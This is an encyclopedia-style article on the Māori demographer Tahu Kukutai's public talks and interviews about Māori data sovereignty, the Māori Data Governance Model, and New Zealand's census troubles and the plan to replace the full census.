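# Tahu Kukutai's public lectures and media interviews on data sovereignty

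## Tahu Kukutai and the public record of her talks and interviews

Tahu Kukutai (born 1971) is a Māori demographer and sociologist, and a professor of demography at the University of Waikato in Aotearoa New Zealand. She studies how the Māori population grows, ages and moves, and how governments count it. She also helped found the movement for Māori data sovereignty, the claim that data about Māori people, lands and knowledge should be subject to Māori governance. For about a decade she has argued for this in talks and interviews, to officials, researchers, museum staff and radio listeners. Some of these talks and interviews are much better preserved than others.

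Tahu Kukutai gives her tribal affiliations as Ngāti Tiipa, Ngāti Māhanga, Ngāti Kinohaku and Te Aupōuri in her *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (2025), a statement for the Waitangi Tribunal, the commission that hears Māori claims against the state. The fullest account of her early life is Dale Husband's interview *Tahu Kukutai*, published in 2015 by the online magazine E-Tangata. Her father came from Tūrangawaewae, the marae (communal meeting ground) at Ngāruawāhia, and her mother was an Australian of Scottish and English descent. The family lived in Wellington until Kukutai was nearly nine, then moved to Ngāruawāhia. She descends through her grandfather from the chief Kukutai, who led Ngāti Tiipa at Te Kōhanga, near the mouth of the Waikato River.

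Kukutai began her career as a journalist. After a Māori journalism course in Rotorua, she worked for the Auckland Star and later for Mana Māori Media, where she interviewed Alex Haley, the American author of *Roots*. She told Husband that she had been "a hopeless journalist", partly because she disliked asking intrusive questions. She also remembered editors at the Star, mostly Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent), who rewrote stories to fit "the narrow frame of what they saw as Māori news". She later made much the same complaint about official statistics, which use material supplied by Māori but framed by others.

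Kukutai came to demography by accident. She returned from England to help look after her sick grandfather, enrolled in history at Waikato and took a paper in population studies. Ian Pool, who directed the university's Population Studies Centre for decades, talked her into a master's degree in demography. She then spent five years at Stanford, completing a doctorate in sociology in 2010. In 2015 she thought she was probably the only Māori demographer in a university post. She was cheerful about the growth of the Māori population, from 42,000 in 1896 to more than 700,000 in Aotearoa by the time of the interview.

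Ten years later the national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, gave her its Te Rangi Hiroa Medal for research on Indigenous data sovereignty and Indigenous demography. In the society's *2025 Te Rangi Hiroa Medal* (2025), she described her work as "making people count" and said that a field that had a handful of Māori in it 15 years earlier was now a busy community.

### The Māori terms and the treaty

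Māori organise their society through whānau (extended families), hapū (sub-tribes) and iwi (tribes). People belong to these groups through whakapapa, the genealogy that ties them to ancestors, places and each other. Cousins share whakapapa, which is a large part of why Kukutai says that groups, and not only individuals, have a stake in data.

A taonga is a treasured thing that people must protect and pass on. A kaitiaki is a guardian who looks after a taonga and answers to others for its care. People judge that care by tikanga, the customary values, rules and practices of Māori life. Kukutai used two of these terms in a question for the Royal Society: "what does it take to be a good kaitiaki of our digital taonga?"

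Te Tiriti o Waitangi is the Māori text of the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown made in 1840. In the first article, the chiefs gave the Crown kāwanatanga, or government. In the second, the Crown guaranteed the chiefs, the hapū and the people tino rangatiratanga, their own full authority, over their lands, their villages and all their taonga. In the English text, the chiefs instead cede sovereignty outright and keep possession of lands, forests and fisheries. Most of the chiefs signed the Māori text, and Kukutai bases her arguments on it. She uses "the Crown" to mean the New Zealand state as the party that still owes the guarantee.

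If data about Māori is a taonga, the second article covers it and the Crown has a duty to protect it. Kukutai told the tribunal that it is a taonga, and that the Crown had been negligent in protecting data about Māori women. A sceptic would question whether data can be a taonga, since nobody in 1840 was thinking of databases.

### Three meanings of data sovereignty

Kukutai defined three terms in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2017), her slides for the Te Ritorito forum. Data sovereignty ordinarily means that data is subject to the laws of the nation where it is stored. Indigenous data sovereignty means that data is subject to the laws of the nation it came from, which can be a tribal nation. Māori data sovereignty is the right of Māori to access, use, govern and control Māori data.

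If a Ngāti Tiipa patient's health record is stored on a server in Sydney, Australian law governs it under the ordinary definition of data sovereignty. Under the Indigenous definition, the law of the place and people it came from governs it, which might mean New Zealand law, the authority of the hapū, or some arrangement between them. The Māori definition requires that Māori have authority over the record, wherever it is stored, so a record in an Auckland data centre could fail to meet it just as easily.

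The storage rule roughly describes how legal jurisdiction works, while the other two statements are claims about how it ought to work. Kukutai acknowledges that the state has not accepted those claims. She told the tribunal that the Crown has been reluctant to recognise Māori data sovereignty in any practical way. She also distinguishes sovereignty, which is a right, from data governance, which is how that right is exercised, through rules and bodies that determine who may collect, hold, link, share and use data.

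The definition of Māori data has widened over the years. The 2017 slides list data that Māori produce, data that others produce about Māori, and data about Māori resources. By 2025 the definition covered any "digital or digitisable" information or knowledge about, from or connected to Māori. "Digitisable" extends it to a genealogy that exists only in an elder's memory or a family notebook. Because Māori are among the people in nearly every government file, "connected to" also covers much of what any department holds. In the same evidence, Kukutai concedes that the definition's boundaries need work and calls for a classification framework to settle, among other things, which data should count as Māori data.

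Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* (2023) gives almost the same three definitions for general readers, and adds a looser sense of data sovereignty as anyone's ability to control their own data. This is weak corroboration because the Society's definition of Indigenous data sovereignty closely follows the wording on Kukutai's 2017 slide, its summary quotes two works on which she is lead author, and it prints her endorsement beneath.

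### The organisations she speaks from

Kukutai works at Te Ngira, the University of Waikato's institute for population research. Her slides up to 2019 use its old name, the National Institute of Demographic and Economic Analysis. When she speaks about data, though, she usually does so as a member of one of several overlapping groups.

Kukutai is a founding member of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, which advocates for Māori rights and skills across the whole life of data, from storage and security to access and control. Hudson and Kukutai (2018), in *Te Mana Raraunga*, traced the network to a workshop on Indigenous data sovereignty in Canberra in June 2015, followed by a Statistics New Zealand workshop in August and a founding hui (meeting) that October. Kukutai also helped found the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which links people doing similar work in other countries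 and promotes the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics) for handling Indigenous data.

The Data Iwi Leaders Group has a different standing because it is the data group of the National Iwi Chairs Forum, where tribal leaders meet. Kukutai is one of its technicians, or specialist advisers. The group's operational arm, Te Kāhui Raraunga, published the Māori Data Governance Model, a framework for how agencies should handle Māori data. Mathieson (2026), in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, dates Te Kāhui Raraunga to 2019 and describes its newest project, a storage network for Māori organisations that is independent of government systems.

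Kukutai is Co-Director of Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, New Zealand's Māori Centre of Research Excellence, which is based at the University of Auckland. The centre funds and publishes Māori research, including *MAI Journal* (2026).

Kukutai has quite often helped write the new reports that journalists ask her about. The NZ Herald quoted her on a Te Kāhui Raraunga paper against offshoring, the storing of a country's data in other countries, and identified her as the paper's co-author and a technician for the group behind it. At the tribunal she urged the Crown to adopt the Māori Data Governance Model and said there were "no valid reasons" to refuse. Her footnotes show that she is the Model's first-named author. None of this is hidden, and the field is so small that it is hard to see who else reporters would have called in the early years. But she is praising documents she helped write, so the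 case for them needs support from people who did not write them.

### Lectures, radio and print

Most of the lectures date from 2017 to 2019. Kukutai, Hudson and Cormack's *Indigenous and Māori Data Sovereignty* (2017), a July briefing for policy agencies, followed Te Ritorito in April 2017. In 2018 she spoke at the government's Data Summit, at a hui on Māori data futures, at a data science conference in Botswana and at the National Digital Forum. The 2019 record consists of an abstract of a talk to research computing staff, *Indigenous data sovereignty* (2019), and slides for a webinar on 14 October, *Māori, Census 2018 and data sovereignty* (2019).

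Her slides are a good source for her definitions but give little of her reasoning. The Te Ritorito deck still has its speaker's notes, but one reads only "Mihi mihi" (greetings) and another breaks off mid-sentence. Some of the wording is borrowed, with credit, from Te Mana Raraunga or its American counterpart. The tribunal brief is a much better source for a full argument in her own words, although she wrote it for a legal purpose and with a lawyer acting.

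Radio is the largest part of the record and the hardest to quote. RNZ's *Tahu Kukutai*, the public broadcaster's index of her appearances, runs from a panel on 6 January 2014 to an undated item on the cost of scrapping the census. Excluding two repeats, it lists 18 items, each with audio and a summary of a sentence or two. Nine concern the census, and only two are mainly about who owns data or where it is stored. Seven of the summaries name her, but none contains a sentence that is clearly hers. The statement that the FBI could copy data held in New Zealand, which introduces an item on cloud storage, and the phrase "botched census" are the words of a producer or presenter. The summaries establish what the programmes were about, but only the audio can establish what Kukutai said.

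The University of Waikato (2025), which lists its demographers' media work, is the better guide for dates. Kukutai's appearances on the list cluster in two periods. Waatea News, the Spinoff, RNZ and Stuff all featured her between 28 July and 1 August 2022, when cloud storage and a change in the law on state data collection were in the news. Between February and June 2023 the subject was the census, and she appeared on RNZ's podcast The Detail on 16 February, in Newsroom and the Herald in April, in the Waikato Times in May, and on RNZ's Nine to Noon on 6 June. Reporters call demographers when there is a count to explain, which is probably why the census dominates her interviews, while the lectures, where she chose the subject, are mostly about data sovereignty.

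Māori media have given her more space. E-Tangata let her talk at length in 2015, and the current affairs programmes The Hui (July 2024) and Te Ao with Moana (2025) have both interviewed her. Waatea, a Māori radio and news service, often reports her views but mostly paraphrases them. Waatea News' *Census shows future Māori* (2024) attributes to her the view that the growth of the Māori population is a magnificent story of resilience and recovery. The phrase may well be hers, but it isn't in quotation marks.

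The material from 2026 needs the same care, and most of it concerns population more than data. In May she co-wrote an article for The Conversation, *NZ is overdue for a population strategy* (2026). On 8 June she spoke in Royal Society Te Apārangi's webinar *Future-proofing Aotearoa*. Two days later, Waatea News' *Fewer Babies, More Pressure* (2026) reported her remarks to an unnamed panel on population, very likely the same event. The article says she has "consistently argued" that Māori need greater control over how others collect, interpret and use their data, but this is background and doesn't show that she raised the point at the panel. The webinar's recording is public, so anyone can check. An undated piece under the same "#population" tag, Waatea News' *Planning for Tomorrow*, reports that she recommended population projections to iwi as a planning tool, again without quoting her directly.

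### The keynote with a missing opening

Kukutai gave a keynote address to the National Digital Forum, which brings together people who work on digital collections in New Zealand's museums, libraries and archives. The Forum's *Keynote* notice gives the date as Wednesday 21 November but omits the year; 2018 is the only year since Te Mana Raraunga was founded when that date fell on a Wednesday. The public version starts where Kukutai turns to Te Mana Raraunga and data sovereignty. The Forum says it withholds the first part "in honour and respect to Ngāti Tiipa", her own hapū.

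The audience in the hall heard the whole talk, but the online version omits part of it because of the standing of a hapū. A museum or library would more usually cite copyright or one person's privacy. The reason given here is close to the rule on Kukutai's slides for the Data Summit the same year, *Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), under which Māori decide which of their data is tapu (restricted) and which is noa (open). It also fits what she told the tribunal seven years later, that Māori authority over data does not rule out sharing, but Māori must decide what to share, with whom and on what terms.

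The Forum does not describe the missing part or say who asked for the cut. A reasonable guess is that it concerned family history. Kukutai later worked with the hapū Ngāti Tiipa to reconstruct its ancestor population. In *If It Don't Talk, It's Not Whakapapa Data*, a case study with the same hapū, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai (2026) call whakapapa highly sensitive and a taonga that needs active protection.

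It was also an easy case because the speaker belonged to the hapū, the host was willing, and the Forum lost very little by withholding half an hour or less of video. But government agencies and cloud companies already hold most of the data Kukutai talks about, and they may have their own reasons for keeping and using it.

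## Why Māori should control Māori data: the argument of the lectures

Kukutai's argument that agencies and companies should give up some control of Māori data has five steps, which she has presented at different times to different audiences. First, people in power collect information to suit themselves. Second, digital life now produces far more information, much of it about people who have no say in its use. Third, privacy law protects individuals but leaves groups exposed. Fourth, data about Māori is a taonga, so it needs a proper guardian. Fifth, a country that learned to look after data in this way would treat everybody better.

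### Power and the limits of privacy

Kukutai made the first point most plainly in July 2022. *Inside the fight for Māori data sovereignty* (Mathias, 2022), an article for the Spinoff, quotes her as saying that "the powerful collect information in a way that benefits themselves". Her example was the census, which rulers once used to tax and conscript people. She concluded that rightful authority over Indigenous data lies with Indigenous people, not the state. A Women in Data Science podcast, *Advocating for indigenous data sovereignty with Tahu Kukutai* (WiDS Worldwide, 2021), had discussed similar ideas seven months earlier. It is mostly the host's summary, so the phrases "data colonialism" and "state surveillance" may not be Kukutai's.

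The history of her own hapū, Ngāti Tiipa, partly supports her argument. *Survivance as Narrative Identity* (Kukutai, Mahuika and colleagues, 2020) describes a count of the Waikato tribes in 1857–58 by Francis Fenton, a magistrate who later became the first chief judge of the Native Land Court. The 1878 census was the last to identify Ngāti Tiipa. From 1886 officials listed only "principal tribes" and counted the hapū as part of Waikato, and after 1901 they stopped counting tribes. But Waata Kukutai, a son of the chief from whom Tahu Kukutai descends, helped Fenton. And in 1844 the missionary Robert Maunsell listed 216 Ngāti Tiipa men, women and children by name, and their descendants now use his list as a source.

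A census can therefore serve those who run it and still benefit Māori. *Māori data governance model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the census has a net value to Māori of $500 million. Kukutai and her colleagues object that Māori appear in more government datasets than other groups, because they deal with government agencies more, yet struggle to access the data and miss much of the benefit. This claim is narrower than the one about the powerful, and easier to check.

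Kukutai presented the second step of the argument at the Te Ritorito forum in April 2017, with a slide headed "Data are everywhere". Her speaker's notes mention data ranging from social media to administrative data, the records that agencies collect in their ordinary work. Another slide showed a scale from low to high control, with tribal registers, the membership lists that iwi keep for themselves, as an example. According to the summary in Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Data Sovereignty*, she told the Society's Speakers' Science Forum in 2023 that everyone is now part of this "data revolution", consciously or not. Because that is true of nearly anyone with a phone, it doesn't yet give Māori a special claim.

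In the abstract of her 2019 talk to research computing staff, Kukutai called individual privacy and ownership Anglo-European legal ideas that "translate poorly" to big and open data. Kukutai (2024) explained why in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, an article for *Science*. She wrote that technology companies can link records and draw inferences about whole groups, and that a person's rights over their own data do little to stop this.

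In 2010 the Ministry of Social Development studied how many adult offenders had been in contact with child welfare or youth justice services, partly to find children who might become "high-cost, high-harm" clients. The ministry's models had no field for ethnicity, and deleting names would not have changed the effect on Māori. Kukutai and her co-authors point out that the results still fell heavily on Māori because the justice system holds so many of them.

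In the other case, from the United States, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai recount how police identified Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer. Police found people in a DNA database who were about as closely related to him as third cousins, then worked through family trees. DeAngelo did not have to supply any DNA himself. Few people will mind that in this instance, but a hapū consists largely of cousins, so a few members who use home testing kits could make the rest identifiable. The New Zealand police began trialling the method on cold cases in 2023.

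Harm to groups is a reason to protect them, but it doesn't by itself justify tribal governance of data, since Parliament could ban the harmful uses for everyone and leave control where it is. Kukutai therefore also appeals to rights that she says Māori already hold. Her 2017 slides trace Indigenous data sovereignty to oral traditions in which knowledge belongs to the collective, with their own rules about genealogies, carvings, songs and chants. The slides also cite domestic treaties and the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. New Zealand's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy, as Kukutai notes in *Science*, so for now these claims challenge existing law more than they rely on it.

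### Taonga, and what the rest of the country might gain

"Data is a taonga," Kukutai said in her 2025 medal interview with Royal Society Te Apārangi, and anyone who has a taonga should be "the best kaitiaki that you can be". This language of guardianship shifts the argument from who owns data to who is responsible for its care. She hasn't always spoken this way, and began that 2019 abstract by calling data the century's most valuable resource. In the 2023 Model, she and her colleagues contrasted the idea of taonga with that description.

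The Waitangi Tribunal's findings partly support her argument. According to the Model, the Tribunal has found that the Māori language and mātauranga (Māori knowledge) are taonga. In a 2021 report on the Trans-Pacific trade agreement, it added that the Crown has a heightened duty to protect Māori interests in the digital domain. But it did not specify which kinds of data are taonga in their own right. A recording of an elder reciting genealogy therefore seems fairly likely to qualify, and a tax return much less likely. The Model treats all Māori data as taonga but accepts that some of it needs more protection.

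It can be hard to tell which records are whakapapa. In two workshops in late 2024, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai gave 23 members of Ngāti Tiipa digital records about the hapū and asked which parts were whakapapa. One record was a mid-twentieth-century coroner's file. People who knew the family recognised from the surnames and ages that they were reading about siblings, and a younger member then worked out that one of them was the sister of a woman in the room. An archivist could not have known that from the file. This is good evidence for leaving such judgements to the hapū. It also makes a rule very hard to draft, since whether a page is a taonga depends on who is reading it.

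In the fifth step, Kukutai addresses everyone else. "I think the challenge is actually for the nation," she said in the medal interview, and asked how the whole country could be a good kaitiaki of its digital information. She had told Mathias in 2022 that good data governance pushes government towards standards that help everyone, "especially communities that are over-surveilled and stigmatised". The Model's reasoning is that a data system deserves trust when it works for the people who trust the state least, and that Māori tend to be among them in surveys.

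This is plausible, since practices designed for one group can also help others. It is a weak argument for Māori authority, however, because a government could copy the good practices and keep control. Kukutai doesn't seem to expect much from that approach. "True transformation is outside the kāwanatanga system," she told Mathias, meaning outside the machinery of government.

### Four questions and a model for government

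The 2023 forum talk was called "Māori data sovereignty: A model of 'good data' for the future". It turned on four questions: whose data, whose control, whose values and whose benefit? For the 2018 Data Summit Kukutai had used three, asking whose data, whose decisions and whose ethics. Benefit was the addition. Put to a child's school record, the questions ask whether it belongs to the child, the whānau or the ministry, who can release it, by what standards, and whether an iwi running a reading programme gets any use from it. (The forum's material on ChatGPT came from the other speaker, James Maclaurin of the University of Otago.)

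Her interview that year on RNZ's Nights programme, about Royal Society Te Apārangi's data sovereignty report, *Mana Raraunga*, started instead with personal data. The questions in RNZ's summary are about "your data": who owns it, whether someone can change it, and what happens if you want it forgotten. *Mana Raraunga* asks who defines data and who benefits, which is closer to her own list. A listener who came for advice on personal privacy would have needed the third step of her argument to see why the programme covered Māori data sovereignty.

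At the forum, Kukutai presented the Māori Data Governance Model as the practical answer. Te Kāhui Raraunga had released it in June 2023 under an agreement between the Data Iwi Leaders Group and Stats NZ, the national statistics office. Senior staff from 16 government agencies had joined iwi and other Māori representatives in workshops in 2020. Māori experts then wrote the model, while officials looked at what would help or block its use.

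Kukutai and colleagues gave the Model five values: nurture data as a taonga, be accountable, put iwi and Māori data in iwi and Māori hands, use data for good, and decolonise data systems. The Royal Society's summary of the talk lists four of these and leaves out accountability, the one that would affect an agency first. The Model puts the values into practice through eight pou, or pillars: workforce, infrastructure, collection, protection, access and return, use, quality, and classification. The other seven depend on classification, since an agency can't protect Māori data until it knows which of its data is Māori data.

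An agency that began with the workforce pillar would review its analysis for what the Palawa (Aboriginal Tasmanian) scholar Maggie Walter calls BADDR data. This is data that is used to blame Māori, aggregates them misleadingly, omits context, focuses on deficits or restricts access. The Model gives the 2010 study of offenders as an example. The agency would then rate its staff as new, proficient or expert at handling Māori data, and train them. The notice for an undated webinar by Kukutai says past practices have produced plenty of data on Māori disadvantage but a "data desert" for anyone planning self-determination.

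The layer above the pillars, called authority, contains most of the political proposals. The authors discuss a Chief Māori Data Steward with powers equivalent to those of the Government Chief Data Steward, who is the head of Stats NZ. They also suggest audits, public registers of breaches, conditions on government contracts, a Māori code under the Privacy Act and, eventually, a dedicated law. Their precedent for the law is the 2017 Act that made the Whanganui River a legal person. They warn that without such measures the Model could be "diluted to voluntary guidance".

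*Māori data*, a government standard on information sharing published on dns.govt.nz, refers agencies to the Model and repeats its advice. Before signing a sharing agreement, agencies should record where the data came from and why it was collected, and talk early to their own Māori advisers. This is sensible, but the standard only recommends these steps, using words like "should" and "consider", and talking to internal advisers is not the same as consulting an iwi.

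The Model still allows non-Māori to use Māori data, on explicit conditions. It treats government reform as insufficient and calls for a separate system outside the public sector, so that iwi and hapū have sovereignty over their own data.

### Counting our Tūpuna

Kukutai's best example of such a system at small scale is a project with her own hapū. "Counting our Tūpuna" (ancestors) began with a research grant of $735,000 over three years. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Counting our tūpuna in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2016) described it as the country's first attempt to reconstruct a full population. The team planned to reconstruct three generations of a Waikato hapū by linking records into families, adding oral tradition, and using Bayesian statistics, which combine prior knowledge with incomplete evidence. They could then estimate how settlement and the loss of land had affected the hapū's numbers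 and survival.

Ngāti Tiipa gave permission twice, first at a marae committee meeting and again at an open gathering of more than 100 descendants. The university's ethics committee also approved the interviews. Three researchers from the hapū then recorded 15 elders talking about the river, the land, family names and burial places. Kukutai and colleagues let each elder choose whether their recording went into a digital archive, which the project was still building and Ngāti Tiipa would control. The elders could use pseudonyms, but all of them asked for their real names to be used. The elders, or the families of those who had died, checked the article before submission.

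The project also gathered documents. In *The alienation of the Opuatia Block*, a report written for the project, Whitehead (2021) used digital mapping to study the loss of land that the Crown had confiscated and then returned to the hapū in the 1860s. In 2025 Kukutai described the whole project as "a massive data collection and repatriation exercise", covering ancestors from about 1750 to 1900. After this work, the hapū built its own whakapapa database. She called the project demography "with the people, by the people, for the people".

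In this case, the answer to all four of Kukutai's questions is Ngāti Tiipa. The conditions were unusually favourable because the lead researcher belonged to the hapū, her father was on the team, the work was publicly funded, and no agency had to give up any records, since copying an archival record leaves the original in place. In the medal interview, Kukutai did not discuss who may open the database or what happens when two families remember a line of descent differently.

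### A moa genome in two databases

Kukutai has since applied the principle to birds. In May 2024, Edwards, Cloutier and colleagues published a draft genome of the little bush moa in *A nuclear genome assembly of an extinct flightless bird*. They had recovered almost 900 million letters of its DNA from a fossil bone found in the South Island and kept in a Toronto museum. They put the sequence in the Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository, where Māori guardians decide who may use data from culturally important species. The data was also in GenBank, an American database open to anyone.

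The second copy largely defeats the purpose of the first. Kukutai and Black (2024), in *CARE-ing for Indigenous nonhuman genomic data*, concluded that Indigenous control "is often illusory", even when scientists mean well. It was probably too late by then to fix this case. Gillian Gibb, a zoologist at Massey University, told Scimex in *Little bush moa genome shines a light on NZ's extinct native birds* (2024) that an earlier draft had come out in 2019. Gibb also thought it was great to have the resource published, as scientists usually do. Open data lets others check results and build on them, and many funders and journals require it.

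Kukutai and Black, a Māori scientist at Lincoln University, reply that open science does not benefit everyone equally. They want journals to accept controlled repositories as an alternative, and they give working examples. Anyone who wants the genomes of mānuka plants from the lands of Rangitāne o Manawatū must ask that iwi. For the kākāpō, a rare parrot, government conservation staff and the Ngāi Tahu iwi manage access together. In Scoop's *Researchers Make The Case For Extending Indigenous Data Sovereignty In Science*, Black said that Māori data sovereignty "doesn't mean data gets locked away". Still, scientists who have to ask may be refused or wait a long time for approval, and the case for openness rests largely on avoiding those refusals and delays.

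The moa also shows that the most important of the five steps is the one about whakapapa, which in Māori thought joins people to other species, and the duty of care that goes with a taonga. The argument about inference does not apply, because nobody can profile an extinct bird or invade its privacy. A reader who accepted Māori control of health records because of the risk of profiling therefore has no reason yet to accept Māori control of data about the moa.

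### Who speaks for the collective

By 2026 a plan to recreate the moa had raised the harder problem of who could give permission on behalf of Ngāi Tahu. Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, wants to produce a moa-like bird by editing the genes of a living relative. In 2025 it announced a partnership with the film-maker Peter Jackson, the Ngāi Tahu Research Centre and a company tied to one Ngāi Tahu hapū. In Te Ao Māori News' *Māori experts concerned for moa de-extinction project and Māori involvement* (2026), the Otago geneticist Phillip Wilcox said, "I don't know who permissioned this work from Ngāi Tahu." He doubted that many of the 18 Ngāi Tahu rūnanga, or local councils, had taken part in the decision. The research centre and the company declined to comment.

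Black was among the project's critics, and the article does not quote Kukutai. The dispute is awkward for the position Black and Kukutai share. If a research centre and one hapū's company can speak for the iwi, then Māori authority has approved a project that Black thinks breaches Indigenous values. If they can't, outsiders need more guidance than "ask the kaitiaki" to find out who can.

People also belong to several collectives at once, and Kukutai's own hospital file would concern at least four. Her *Science* article comes closest to an answer with the "Multiple communities" label, one of a set of digital tags that Māori and American researchers designed for data on plants, animals and other genetic resources. The label indicates that more than one community has rights in the data, but it does not rank them or resolve disputes between them. Kukutai concedes that some of her examples may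 be at the "soft" end of data rights.

In her own research, Kukutai seeks consent from both the collective and the individual. For the 2024 workshops, she and Tarapa-Dewes obtained consent from the marae committee and then from each participant, so the hapū could not commit anyone to taking part. This protects a member who wants to stay out, but it does less for one who wants to go ahead when relatives object. They give the example of adoption. DNA databases help adopted people find their whānau, which they accept is a real benefit, but they fear that without collective oversight extractive uses may outweigh it. An adopted woman looking for her mother might reasonably ask why a committee should be involved. A rule that the collective decides about shared genealogy, while each person keeps the right to learn their own parentage, would resolve much of this difficulty, though it would disclose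 some shared information.

### How far practice has followed

*Poipoia Te Kākano Kia Puāwai* (King, Paki Paki and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of the field. The reviewers searched for publications that apply Māori concepts to put data sovereignty or data governance into practice. They found 2,413 records, 32 of which met their criteria. These used 21 concepts, most often kaitiakitanga (guardianship) and then rangatiratanga (authority). Because the survey covers only published work, it can't show how many datasets have been transferred, and it would miss an iwi that runs its own register without publishing about it. Donna Cormack, one of the reviewers, also co-wrote the Model.

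Some of this is already happening in practice. Te Whata, a website that Te Kāhui Raraunga launched in 2020, gives more than 100 iwi and related groups access to figures about their own people. Kukutai and colleagues write that iwi used it during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign to decide which streets to visit. The Ministry of Health supplied those figures, so iwi gained access to the data but were still some way from controlling it. A special issue of the Royal Society's journal in August 2026 includes a governance model that the iwi Ngāti Hauiti is using with its research partner. In *Te Pā Raraunga and Māori Data Sovereignty Special* (2026), Whakauae reports "substantial progress", but Whakauae is that partner, and one of its researchers co-edited the issue.

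King and colleagues also found that the literature pays less attention to the priorities of Māori children and young people, disabled Māori, and takatāpui (Māori of diverse sexualities and genders). A tribal body may not always be the obvious representative for these groups. West writes in *Storying Māori data sovereignty* that universities, companies and government have all promised to align their policies with Māori data sovereignty, but many of the Māori she talked to in daily life did not know what it was or why it might matter to them.

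## Counting Māori: the census interviews

RNZ has asked Kukutai about the census more often than about anything else. In her slides for the October 2019 webinar, she called it "THE most important Government data collection". The government uses it to set the number of electorates, including the Māori electorates, whose voters enrol on a separate Māori roll. It also uses census figures to share out health funding and to monitor its Treaty obligations. Iwi use them for planning and in settlements with the Crown.

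New Zealand Parliament's *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026), as introduced, set out one such calculation, the Māori electoral population for local elections. The Government Statistician multiplies the share of enrolled Māori who are on the Māori roll by the number of Māori in the census. If half of enrolled Māori are on the Māori roll and the census counts a million Māori, the result is 500,000. If the census misses a tenth of those people, the result falls to 450,000. The total includes children, although they can't vote, so missing a child reduces representation as much as missing an adult.

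In *Expert perspective*, a November 2025 article for Royal Society Te Apārangi, Kukutai puts the median age at 27 for Māori and 42 for Pākehā, with 30% of Māori under 15. She compares the Pākehā age structure to a barrel and the Māori one to a triangle. By mid-century, she writes, children with Māori ancestry will make up 31% of all New Zealanders under 15. Many will also have Pākehā or Pacific ancestry, so they aren't a separate population. Planners who undercount young Māori families now will misjudge a large part of the future workforce.

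Waatea News covered similar topics on 20 July 2026 in *Planning for Tomorrow*, but identified its source only as "one of New Zealand's leading Māori demographers". Kukutai fits the description, but so might others in a field that she says has grown. The article's advice to iwi about population projections may therefore not be hers.

### The 2018 census and its repair

In 2018 Stats NZ tried to move the census online, and the chief statistician resigned after response rates fell. According to Kukutai's slides, the national rate fell from 93.2% in 2013 to 87.5%, and the Māori rate from 89.7% to 74.3%, including people with only a partial form.

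Stats NZ filled the gaps with older census answers, with administrative data, and with imputation, which means estimating a missing answer statistically. The slides show where it found people's ethnicity:

| Where the ethnicity came from | Māori (%) | European (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Form filled in for 2018 | 70.9 | 88.5 |
| Form filled in for 2013 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Other government records | 13.1 | 3.8 |
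| Imputation | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Nearly three in ten Māori entries therefore came from somewhere other than the 2018 form, against about one in nine European entries.

Kukutai sat on the panel of outside experts that judged the quality of the repaired data, and she spent much of her webinar reporting its findings. The findings were more favourable than the slide heading "Early warning signs of a census crisis" might suggest. The panel endorsed Stats NZ's methods and found the data on Māori descent accurate enough. It marked the ethnicity data down from high quality to moderate, and warned that quality generally fell further for smaller groups and smaller areas. Stats NZ could not place 8% of the population in a particular dwelling, so the household and family data were generally poor.

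The iwi data failed altogether, and the panel concluded that Stats NZ had not met its Treaty obligations. The repair had produced a usable count of Māori as one population, which is what the electoral calculation needs, but it did not help an iwi work out how many of its members live in Hamilton. The panel was also uneasy about how much the repair relied on other government records, and whether the public, and Māori in particular, had accepted that use. Seven years later, the government proposed to make this emergency measure the normal method.

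### Working through whānau in 2023

Stats NZ brought back paper forms for the 2023 census. During the count, the NZ Herald reported Kukutai's view that the agency had learned a lot from 2018 but needed a wider whānau approach to Māori and Pacific people. The article paraphrases her and doesn't describe the approach in detail, but presumably it means reaching people through relatives and organisations they already trust. The article attributed the slow response to low trust and disinformation. One in five people had still not completed a form, and two in five among those of Māori and Pacific descent.

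The article said 2023 was tracking "even worse" than 2018, but it compared an unfinished count with a finished one. In the end, 88% of the population returned a form in 2023, compared with 83.3% who completed an individual form in 2018.

Some evidence supports the whānau approach. In a pilot during the 2023 census, iwi collected data in their own areas, and Māori participation reached up to 92%, according to a news report that Kukutai cites in her evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal. Lilley (2026), in *Changing how we count*, also concludes that Māori-led partnerships improved participation and data quality in some areas. The 92% figure is the best result, and a pilot tends to get extra staff and attention. Still, it is well above the national figure, and it suggests that many people who ignore a government letter will answer someone they know.

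### The decision to end the full count

On 18 June 2025 Shane Reti, then the statistics minister, announced that there would be no census in 2028. From 2030, Stats NZ would produce yearly statistics mainly from tax, education, health, student loan and injury claim records. It would also survey a sample of households each year, starting in 2027, to fill gaps. RNZ's *Five-yearly Census to be scrapped from 2030* (2025) quotes Reti as saying that the traditional census was "no longer financially viable", which was his main reason for the change. The 2023 census had cost $325 million, and its first results were not available until the middle of 2024. Mary Craig, the acting chief statistician, acknowledged that some of the records were not yet good enough.

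Kukutai replied the same week in Science Media Centre's *Nationwide census scrapped*, a collection of expert comments. She said it made no sense to give up the census when administrative data had "glaring data gaps", especially for iwi, Māori and Pacific people. Her main example was iwi affiliation, which a tax office has no reason to ask about. She said Stats NZ had no reliable source of iwi data for the whole population other than the census, so the quality of that data would quickly decline.

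The annual survey would help only a little. It would eventually reach 60,000 households, or roughly 3% of the country. At that rate, the sample would include about 60 members of an iwi of 2,000 people, too few to divide by age or district. Pooling five years of responses would give about 300, but would sacrifice the up-to-date figures that the change is meant to provide. How well iwi are counted will depend largely on the "tailored solutions" that Stats NZ has promised for Māori.

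Kukutai declared in her statement that she has worked for the organisations that want more Māori control of data. Two experts who declared no conflicts shared much of her concern. Rhema Vaithianathan, who directs a social data centre at Auckland University of Technology, said about 30% of ethnicities were missing from police data. Bill Kaye-Blake, an economist, said his institute had found that the 2018 census relied more on administrative data in rural Māori communities.

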